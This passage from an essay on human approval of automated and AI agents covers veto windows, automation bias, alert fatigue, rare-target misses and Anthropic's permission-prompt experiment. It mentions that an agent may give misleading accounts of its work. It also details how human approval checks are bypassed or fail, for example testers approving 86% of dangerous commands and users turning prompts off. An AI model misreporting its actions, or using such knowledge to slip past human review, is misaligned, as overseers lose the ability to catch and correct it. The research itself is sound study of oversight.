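To stop an action during a veto window, a person has to notice the announcement, understand it, decide and send the refusal before the deadline. The window should be long enough for all four steps even when the response is slow, since a window that fits the average response will often be too short.

Suppose it takes the approver 10 minutes on average to notice an announcement, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means she is equally likely to notice it in any given minute, however long it has already been waiting. Once she notices, a careful review takes 33 seconds, or 0.55 minutes, including the click to refuse, and she stops 75.8% of the harmful proposals that she judges. In a window of W minutes, the share of harmful actions she stops is:

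0.758 × (1 − e^(−(W − 0.55) ÷ 10))

For a 15-minute window, the part in brackets is 0.764, so she judges about 76% of the proposals in time and stops about 58% of the harmful ones. Other lengths give:

| Window | Proposals she doesn't judge in time | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 64% | 27% |
| 15 minutes | 24% | 58% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 76% |

Lengthening the veto window from 15 to 30 minutes stops another 14% of harmful actions, but extending it to an hour adds only 4%. The reviewer stops at most 75.8% of them however long the window is, because the remaining failures are errors of judgement.

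A longer window also delays more payments. Each proposal the reviewer judges prevents an average loss of $1.52 (75.8% of $2.00) and takes $0.55 of her time at $60 an hour, for a net gain of $0.97 before counting false refusals. If every payment waits the full window and waiting costs $0.25 an hour, the best length is about 32 minutes. Beyond that, the extra delay costs more than the extra reviews save.

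With the same figures, a gate would be even better, because she would judge every payment and the average one would wait less than 11 minutes, at a cost of about 4 cents. A window makes more sense if the approver might be away for days or if even a short delay is expensive.

The exponential distribution probably understates the effect of absences. If the approver is out of the office on one day in four, the 15-minute window stops only 43% of harmful actions, and a window of several hours stops at most 57%. A company should measure how long its approvers take to notice announcements, including those they never opened. It should also pause the window outside working hours, because a two-hour window that opens at five on Friday would otherwise close before anyone is back.

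Batches cause a different problem. At 33 seconds each, the approver can judge 27 proposals in 15 minutes. If the agent announces all 300 at nine in the morning with the same deadline, 273 go out unread even if she starts at once and works without a break. The company would have to spread out the announcements or give her 2 hours and 45 minutes to review them all.

#### Fifteen seconds to veto a missile

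The Patriot missile system's 15-second veto, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues discuss, shows the danger of giving operators too little time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles killed three airmen aboard a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator watching the screen takes five seconds on average to notice a new engagement and needs ten more to judge it. If the notice times are again exponential, he runs out of time in 37% of cases. He also has little opportunity to get new information, such as by asking another unit whether it has aircraft in the area, so even if he decides in time whether to veto, he may be relying on the same data that misled the computer.

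The designers made the system fire by default because, if the target is an incoming missile, waiting for consent could kill the people it is aimed at. The harm from delay (D) is then enormous. But the expected harm from a wrong action (p × L) is also enormous if the target might be a friendly aircraft. More reliable identification would have helped more than either default.

Besides the lack of time, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point to displays that were confusing and often wrong, and to operators' lack of training in a very complex system. They also cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable. For these reasons, another 15 seconds with the same display might not have saved either aircraft.

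### Intervening too early or too late

Even a long veto window is hard to use if evidence of a problem arrives gradually. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this in air traffic control, where planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods argue that this puts the controller in a double bind. If she steps in early, she has little evidence to justify restricting traffic, but if she waits for the evidence, the situation may have become too difficult to manage.

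Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot received the rules of the proposed system and a map of a simulated incident. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft's radio failed, shortly after it reported that it was starting to climb. Nobody knew its altitude or where it would go next.

One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might require twice the necessary spacing. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft could have made things worse, because nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would have been little use unless the controllers knew where the silent aircraft was heading. One controller finally asked whether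 they had to do anything at all.

The group couldn't decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how closely to control them, and each choice limited the others. Intervening early meant controlling many aircraft, because nobody knew yet which ones were in danger, while intervening late meant controlling only a few but giving them detailed instructions in very little time.

An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to decide when it should sound. An early alarm interrupts people over problems that would have resolved themselves, while a late one leaves them to deal with a crisis. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead report continuously how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can investigate before taking over.

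Experience may not help much either. When a controller steps in early and nothing happens, she can't tell whether she prevented an accident or interfered unnecessarily. That can make her more willing to wait, until a close call frightens her into stepping in early again.

This account of a hard job is persuasive, but it is based on a small group who worked with a static display and no time limit. Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs in their other simulated incidents, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They didn't measure how often controllers intervened too early or too late, or compare these controllers with others who had to approve each manoeuvre.

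Air traffic control also differs from an ordinary veto window because the controllers were watching a situation develop, while the approver in accounts payable sees one payment that doesn't change while she thinks. Cancelling it is as easy in the last minute of the window as in the first. She faces a double bind too, because if she doesn't hear back from the supplier before the deadline, she must either refuse a payment that is probably fine or let it through and hope it is legitimate.

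A "hold" button would largely solve this. It would turn the veto window into an approval gate for that one payment, stopping the clock until she had an answer. At $0.25 an hour, she would need little evidence to justify using it. The controllers had no such option, because delaying an aircraft in flight means moving it somewhere else.

### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes even a short question takes too long. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer who studied how people and machines should share authority, analysed the decision to abandon a take-off after an engine fails. The crew has to begin stopping before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1. Beyond that speed there may not be enough runway left to stop, and it is normally safer to continue the take-off on the remaining engines.

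Suppose the aircraft is gaining four knots a second and an engine fails four knots below V1. The pilots have one second to notice the warning, decide whether it is genuine and start braking. If the computer needs their consent to brake, the answer will probably come after V1, when stopping is the wrong choice. A veto window long enough for the pilots to use would also delay braking until after V1.

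Inagaki concluded that the pilot should have the final say during take-off if the failure comes early enough for a considered decision, but that the computer should be able to act by itself if the failure comes just before V1. His mathematical model allowed for false alarms, so the computer doesn't always have to be right for his argument to hold. But it does have to be right often enough, and engineers must be able to specify in advance when a person would have too little time to decide.

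Cummings, Bruni and colleagues similarly accept management by exception for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a critical state, but consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is much more uncertain. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive, but people can restart the reactor, whereas they can't undo a missile launch.

An accounts-payable agent rarely has to act within seconds, but it might need to stop payments at night. Suppose it finds at 2 a.m., an hour before the next payment run, that someone has changed the bank details of 20 suppliers. If there is a 5% chance of fraud with $48,000 at stake, letting the run go ahead costs $2,400 on average. Freezing it until morning costs, say, $500 in late payments. The agent should freeze the run without asking, tell the approver, and let her decide whether to release the money.

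## How people behave when software proposes and they approve

An approver who finds that the agent has frozen a payment run will probably examine it closely, because the freeze is a warning that something may be wrong. But for most of the day, the agent proposes ordinary payments. Nearly all of them are fine, and often nothing on the screen marks the one that isn't. Whether the gate is worth having depends on how well she reviews payments under those conditions.

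Approvers tend to go wrong through automation bias, complacency or both. An approver shows automation bias if she accepts the agent's note that an account is genuine instead of checking for herself, even though a letter in the file contradicts the note. She is complacent if she checks less often than the agent's error rate and the stakes warrant, for example because she has stopped opening the files of risky payments.

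### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. She makes an *error of commission* when she follows the software even though it is wrong.

Suppose the approver's screen shows a warning whenever a supplier's account number differs from the one on file. A fraudster poses as a new supplier, so there is no earlier number to compare and no warning appears. The approver makes an error of omission when she takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the payment is safe and approves it without opening the invoice.

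The next day, the agent proposes to pay a regular supplier into a new account and adds the note "bank details verified". The file also contains a recent letter from the supplier with the old account number. She reads both, trusts the note and approves the payment, which is an error of commission. She would make the same kind of error by refusing an honest invoice that the software had wrongly labelled as fraud. A company that looks only at its fraud losses won't notice those refusals.

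The distinction matters when a company tries to improve the gate. With another automatic warning, fewer frauds reach the approver without a flag, but she also has another reason to relax when she sees no flag.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people monitor better with a computer's help or without it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers who had only the instruments did better.

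The people without an aid may simply have been more attentive, or the aid may have changed how the others worked. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid caused the errors of omission, because people without one were less likely to miss those events. When the aid worked properly, though, people who had it did modestly better than people who didn't.

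An aid can therefore be worth having even if it causes some errors. Suppose it raises the share of events people handle correctly by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 points when it is wrong. If all events matter equally, the aid helps overall as long as it is wrong less than one time in nine.

An approval gate is a less favourable case because it helps only when the agent is wrong, which is when relying on the agent makes the approver perform worse.

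### Steady automation and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when people monitor a machine while doing other work. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

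The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed than those with alternating reliability.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So they were able to monitor the routine, but did it badly when they also had to do other tasks themselves.

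Accounts payable looks more like the difficult version of the experiment. The agent may perform at about the same level for months, and the approver may also have to answer suppliers' calls and close the month's books. If she misses a fraud on a busy day, a manager who tests her in a quiet room may wrongly conclude that she can't have been the problem, or that she needs more training in spotting fraud.

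The experiment still differs importantly from an approval gate, because its participants could ignore the automated task altogether. An approver has to answer every proposal, even if she presses "approve" without looking at the account number.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

The volunteers in the flight simulations were doing an unfamiliar job, so their errors might not be a good guide to how professionals behave. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists of varying experience. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with the help of ratings that supposedly came from an AI system.

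All the groups did worse when the suggested rating was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists then correctly rated only 24.8% of the images, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45.5%, compared with about 82% when the suggestion was right.

The most experienced group got nearly twice as many of these images right as the moderately experienced group, but even they were wrong more than half the time. They had the evidence in front of them and had to choose a rating themselves. An approver who presses "yes" does less than that, so approvers are probably prone to the same kind of error.

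The fall from 82% to 45.5% probably overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Correct suggestions may have raised the 82%, so a radiologist working alone might have scored lower. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. Measuring the harm would require radiologists of the same experience to rate the same images with no suggestion.

### Why experience and instructions don't remove the problem

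In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they have little reason to shift their attention back. The machine's advice also directs their attention, because it gives them an answer before they have looked for one.

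This can lead her to accept wrong advice in at least three ways. She may not open the invoice. She may open it, notice the unfamiliar account number and decide that the agent must know better. Or she may look straight at the number without taking it in. An activity log would reveal only the first, because in the other two cases it would show that she had opened the invoice.

Dratsch and his colleagues hoped to learn more about how radiologists make these decisions by tracking their eyes, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Eye tracking could show whether a radiologist had looked at the suspicious part of an image, but it would be less useful for telling whether she had seen the problem and persuaded herself to dismiss it.

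Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and simple instructions don't get rid of them. The attention account may explain why. After a year in accounts payable, the approver has dealt with 75,000 proposals, 74,925 of them harmless. She has become better at the job, but she has also seen a lot of evidence that she can trust the agent.

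Telling a reviewer to check everything carefully doesn't reduce her other work. If a careful review of the day's proposals takes 2 hours and 45 minutes and she has only 80 minutes, she can't follow the instruction, even if she agrees with it.

People tend to change their behaviour more after seeing the software fail than after seeing it work. They often miss a system's first failure and are better at detecting later ones. This makes rare errors a particular problem. An approver who discovers a fraud every week or two is regularly reminded that the agent makes mistakes. If the agent improved until it made only one harmful proposal a year, she would rarely be reminded and might well miss the next one.

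### How much checking is enough

Some of what looks like complacency may be a sensible use of time. If a system is almost always right and its errors do little harm, a person who rarely checks it is doing what she should. She will occasionally miss an error, but she has more time for other work. Before calling her complacent, a researcher or manager has to say how much checking would have been right.

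The same applies to following advice. Suppose a radiologist is deciding between two ratings. She believes that the software is right 95% of the time, that she is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The software is then right and she is wrong in 19% of all cases (0.95 × 0.20), while she is right and the software is wrong in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time (19/23).

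If she cares only about the number of correct ratings, she should defer to the software every time, but she will then be wrong on every image it gets wrong. A low score on those images therefore doesn't by itself show that she reasoned badly. It is a separate question whether the radiologists in the mammography experiment had good grounds to trust the supposed AI system that much.

This reasoning would be a mistake in accounts payable, because the two errors have very different costs. With the detection rate of 80% and false refusal rate of 2% used earlier, only about one in 26 of the approver's refusals stops any harm, so the agent is usually right when she has doubts. She should still refuse, because approving all those doubtful proposals would lose the company an average of $77 on each ($2,000 ÷ 26), while refusing them costs less than $5 each.

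A company can use the same costs to decide how much checking to expect. Suppose phoning a supplier takes five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, and always reveals a fraud. The call is worth making when:

probability of fraud × loss from the fraud > $5

If a harmful payment costs $2,000, the approver should phone when the probability of harm is above 1 in 400. An average proposal is harmful only 1 time in 1,000, so she should approve it without a call. But the expected loss on a payment to a newly changed account was $960 in the earlier example, far more than the call costs. She can approve ordinary invoices without ever phoning and not be complacent, but skipping the call about the changed account is complacent even if that payment turns out to be genuine.

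This standard also makes the flight simulation harder to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, but even someone who divides her time perfectly between three tasks will miss some. It would have been more informative to compare how often people looked at the automated task with how often they should have.

But sensibly checking less often doesn't explain the whole result. Some people in the constant-reliability group had automation that stayed at the low level, so they had good reason to check it more often. The group as a whole still did worse than people whose automation alternated between levels. If everyone had been checking the right amount, it isn't obvious why constant reliability should have mattered so much.

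The amount of checking that suits the approver may also differ from the amount that is best for the company. She has to fit each phone call into her day, while the company bears the loss from a fraud. If her manager praises her for clearing the queue by noon, skipping the call may make sense for her but hurt the company. The company can narrow that gap by changing how it holds her accountable.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

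If people rely on software because it does so much for them, leaving them more of the work might help. Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more of a task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out.

A meta-analysis found that people and machines together performed better with more automation as long as it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation also gave people less work but left them less aware of what was going on.

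Onnasch and colleagues measured these patterns with rank correlations, which run from −1 (performance always got worse as automation increased) to 1 (it always improved). The average was 0.51 for normal operation and −0.34 after a failure. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. The correlations therefore measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much performance changed.

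The trade-off was sharper, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. An approval gate involves the second, riskier kind, because the agent has already chosen the payment when the approver sees it. But Onnasch and colleagues drew this distinction while looking for explanations of their results, and the evidence comes from only six experiments.

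A "failure" in the meta-analysis also usually meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. The approver would face this if the agent went offline the day before a payment run. Her usual problem is that the agent is working normally and proposes something wrong. The finding about awareness is closer to that problem, but it was weaker, with an average correlation of −0.29. Some experiments found no loss of awareness, or even an improvement.

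#### The dispute over control rooms

In their earlier reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Among the four, more automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three of the four, including Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated aircraft, measured awareness, and none found that it changed.

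Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance during failures didn't appear.

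Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the study's failure scenarios, a valve didn't close, but the software that guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system kept working. More help from working software might well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

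In accounts payable, the equivalent of the broken valve might be a bank that rejects a legitimate payment. An agent that can explain the rejection and propose a correction would help the approver. This is little evidence of whether she would notice that the agent had taken an account number from a fraudster's email.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference in performance, and it didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

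These are strong objections to treating the experiment as a refutation, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning still have a good case against applying the laboratory results directly. Licensed operators work in crews and know the plant, while a student with a few hours' practice has much less knowledge and support to draw on when the software is wrong.

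The accounts-payable approver is not much like either group. She may know her suppliers as well as an operator knows the plant, but she works alone and answers hundreds of brief requests. She also sees harmful proposals much less often than participants in most experiments saw failures, so it is hard to predict how well she would spot one.

### Losing the skill to check

Even an approver who checks at the right times may gradually get worse at recognising mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can take away the practice people need to supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over if something went wrong.

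An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments. After a long period of monitoring, the same operator may overcorrect and make the plant swing back and forth around the target. It is then hard to tell whether strange readings come from the original fault or from the operator's corrections. Operators also usually have to take over because the plant is already behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual.

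Knowledge deteriorates too. People retrieve it more easily if they use it often, and they develop it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators whose successors would never get the same experience. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but a person who takes over suddenly has to act without it.

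Not all of this applies to an approver, who needs little manual skill to refuse a payment. But she does need knowledge to decide when to refuse. If she paid invoices herself for ten years, she may remember that a supplier has always used a local bank and never sends new account details by email. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's proposals, may see nothing odd about a foreign account.

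Bainbridge also thought that people might find it impossible to supervise a computer. Companies often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and consider more factors than a person can. The person supervising then can't check in real time whether the computer applied its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check the details, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

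Watching for rare problems is hard. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an approver can tick a box marked "account number checked" without noticing what the number is.

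Automatic controls can also hide a problem by compensating for it until it is too large to handle. Suppose a supplier overcharges slightly on every order, and the agent books each difference as a rounding adjustment. Each invoice then appears to match its order, so the approver sees nothing wrong, and the loss becomes visible only when someone adds up the adjustments.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that wasn't practical. The approver could similarly process some invoices herself. If she did 30 a week at five minutes each, it would cost $150 a week, or $7,500 over a 50-week year. Each percentage point of detection prevents about $1,500 of losses a year, so the practice would pay for itself if it kept her detection rate at least five points higher than it would be otherwise.

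Nobody knows whether 30 invoices a week would do that. The right number probably depends on how much the approver already knows and whether her usual invoices include unusual ones. Bainbridge expected the most successful systems to need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice from ordinary work. She also warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded tests partly avoid this problem because they don't make the agent itself any worse.

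### Approving the work of AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents built on language models. They argue that using such agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, and that companies do little to prevent this. Many deployments leave supervision to the user, who has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's steps, judging its accuracy and anticipating what could go wrong.

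A plant operator at least supervised a system with a known set of controls. An agent may use many tools and produce long records of its plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. It may also give a misleading account of what it did or why. If the approver relies on that account, reading more of it may make her more confident but no better informed.

Professionals already use shortcuts to cope with this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Even experts relied on AI too much when a task was slightly outside what they knew, such as writing in an unfamiliar programming language. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

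People use these shortcuts because they often work. The shortcuts fail when the error is in something they don't cover. An invoice that matches its order, like code that passes its tests, has met conditions that someone thought of in advance. The fraudulent 48,000-euro invoice could match its order to the cent, because only the account number is wrong and the order doesn't include one.

People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. At an approval gate, they nearly always see the agent's proposal first, because their task begins when it appears. Agents also ask for approval repeatedly, and users may then stop paying close attention to what they approve.

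The evidence that AI use damages people's skills is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on reduced critical thinking, poorer vigilance and the loss of professional skills. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is different from reviewing payments, and a change in brain connectivity doesn't show that someone has become worse at catching fraud. To show that approvers had lost skill, a company would have to follow them for months and compare their detection rates with those of similar people who still did the work by hand.

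It would also need to separate lost skill from reduced effort. If an approver misses a fraudulent account number after a year with the agent, she may no longer know what to look for, or she may know but not have looked. A manager could ask her to examine a few old cases without the agent and with plenty of time. If she finds the frauds, more training in recognising them probably won't help, but better displays, fewer interruptions or more time might.

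Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that poor supervision could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If they treated every approval as evidence of a correct action, an approver who stopped only 5% of harmful proposals would mislabel about 71 of the year's 75 as good. Training on those labels would reinforce the mistakes she was least likely to notice.

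## Deciding how often to ask

An approver has limited time each day. Reviewing the accounts-payable agent's 300 proposals takes her about 81 minutes if she looks at each one quickly, for 16.3 seconds, and 166 minutes if she looks carefully, for 33.2 seconds. These review times, also used earlier, come from research on approvers' screens.

Suppose the approver has only 81 minutes, enough to review all 300 proposals quickly or 147 of them carefully. At the detection rates from the earlier examples, she stops 45% of the harmful proposals if she reviews all 300 quickly. A careful review catches 75.8% of the harmful proposals she reads, but if she reads a random 147, she stops only 37% of the total because she never sees the rest. If the company can pick 147 proposals that contain more than 59% of the harmful ones, reviewing those carefully stops more harmful proposals than reviewing all 300 quickly.

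This calculation assumes that her detection rate depends only on how long she looks. It probably also falls as requests accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue, and it may be low from the start because harmful proposals are rare.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with approval fatigue for decades under the name "alert fatigue". Prescribing software alerts the doctor when a drug might trigger a patient's allergy or interact with another drug. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe anyway, which is like pressing "approve" at a gate. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' responses to a type of alert as they keep seeing it, and adds that fatigue with one type may spread to others. In one study it covers, doctors at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%.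 In another, the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

These high rates don't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still have overridden 92% of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, therefore set out to examine both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate.

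The medical centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. If the redesign kept every significant alert, about one in three alerts was then significant, up from one in 12.

Ancker and colleagues, cited in the same article, provide better evidence of fatigue. They found that the more alerts doctors received per patient visit, the less attention they paid to each. This is only a correlation, and complicated patients could both trigger more alerts and leave doctors more hurried. But it fits the account in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, in which false alarms make overriding a habit and doctors then overlook the alerts that matter.

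### Why people miss rare things

Even a fresh approver may miss a harmful proposal because she hardly ever sees one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

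People might miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that it was mostly the second. The amount of evidence people demanded rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers didn't differ reliably from novices.

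Some of this shift makes sense. At the costs used earlier, the approver should refuse a payment when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 400. If half of all proposals were harmful, she should refuse unless she had overwhelming evidence that a payment was safe. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, she should refuse only if what she sees is at least 2.5 times as likely when a payment is harmful as when it is harmless. The shift is a mistake only if she demands stronger evidence of harm than that before refusing.

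Most laboratory studies use targets that are much more common than fraud in accounts payable. The mobile game Airport Scanner comes closer to the rarity of fraud. Its players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in simulated luggage, and 30 of these appear less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found only 27% of these 30, against 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) reports that detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell.

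Rarity in the game was counted separately for each kind of item, which makes the result more worrying for accounts payable. If the agent's one harmful proposal in 1,000 is sometimes a fraudulent account and sometimes a duplicate invoice, each kind appears less than once in 1,000 proposals. But players were looking for dozens of things at once and had only a score at stake.

#### What helps

Some people may notice the target but press the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Those who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The others, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4% and 10% respectively. Almost all their corrections were of tools they had just missed.

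But the chance to correct an answer didn't remove the effect when people searched realistic X-ray images of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff's participants also answered in under three seconds on average, much faster than an approver reading an invoice, so slips of the finger probably explain fewer of her mistakes. A ten-minute delay between approval and payment would still be a simple way to let her take back an approval.

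Other remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried several changes, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

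Feedback can backfire, though. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, perhaps because they were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find. If a company told its approver every evening that all 300 payments had been fine, she might become less likely to refuse the next bad one.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. When little happens, people start thinking about something else, which makes the effects of rarity harder to separate from those of fatigue.

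The false refusal rate may still help tell the causes apart, which is useful because they have different remedies. Suppose the rested approver's detection rate falls from 45% to 5%. If she now approves most proposals without looking, her false refusal rate falls in the same proportion, from 8.3% to 0.9%. If she still looks at everything but demands far more evidence before refusing, a standard signal-detection model predicts a false refusal rate of about 0.2%. An approver who has stopped looking needs fewer requests, while one who looks but won't refuse needs to see harmful proposals more often, which a company can arrange by adding seeded tests or sending her fewer harmless proposals.

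### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on human approval of an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, asks the user for permission to run commands when it is in manual mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

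Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, software that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers approved. The testers would probably have added little as a second check, since they blocked only six, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the software allowed.

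The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the low-prevalence effect could also cause this drop, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned that dangerous ones are rare.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many people were in each group, or whether the command appeared at a random point. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 before seeing it, part of the fall reflects differences between the groups rather than fatigue.

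Whatever caused the fall in detection, it accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The 5% detection rate used for the tired approver in the earlier gate test comes from this experiment. If asking less often raised that rate to 17% and nothing else changed, the gate would still lose about 8 cents per proposal.

The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It would be a mistake to apply the 13.6% to a finance office, where a missed fraud costs money and the approver has to explain it.

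Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, and it sells an agent that can run longer if it doesn't stop to ask. Even so, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An independent replication would help, preferably with people working on their own projects.

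#### What users do outside the experiment

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This only weakly supports Anthropic's interpretation that many click through without reading, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they engage with plans and are willing to say no. It doesn't show that they catch more harm in them, because a developer may reject a plan when she wants the work done differently, not because she has noticed a danger.

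Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and that another 43% have rules with the same effect, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. About 62% have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. A company that asks too often may therefore end up with no gate, unless it stops people from switching it off.

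### When people write their own rules

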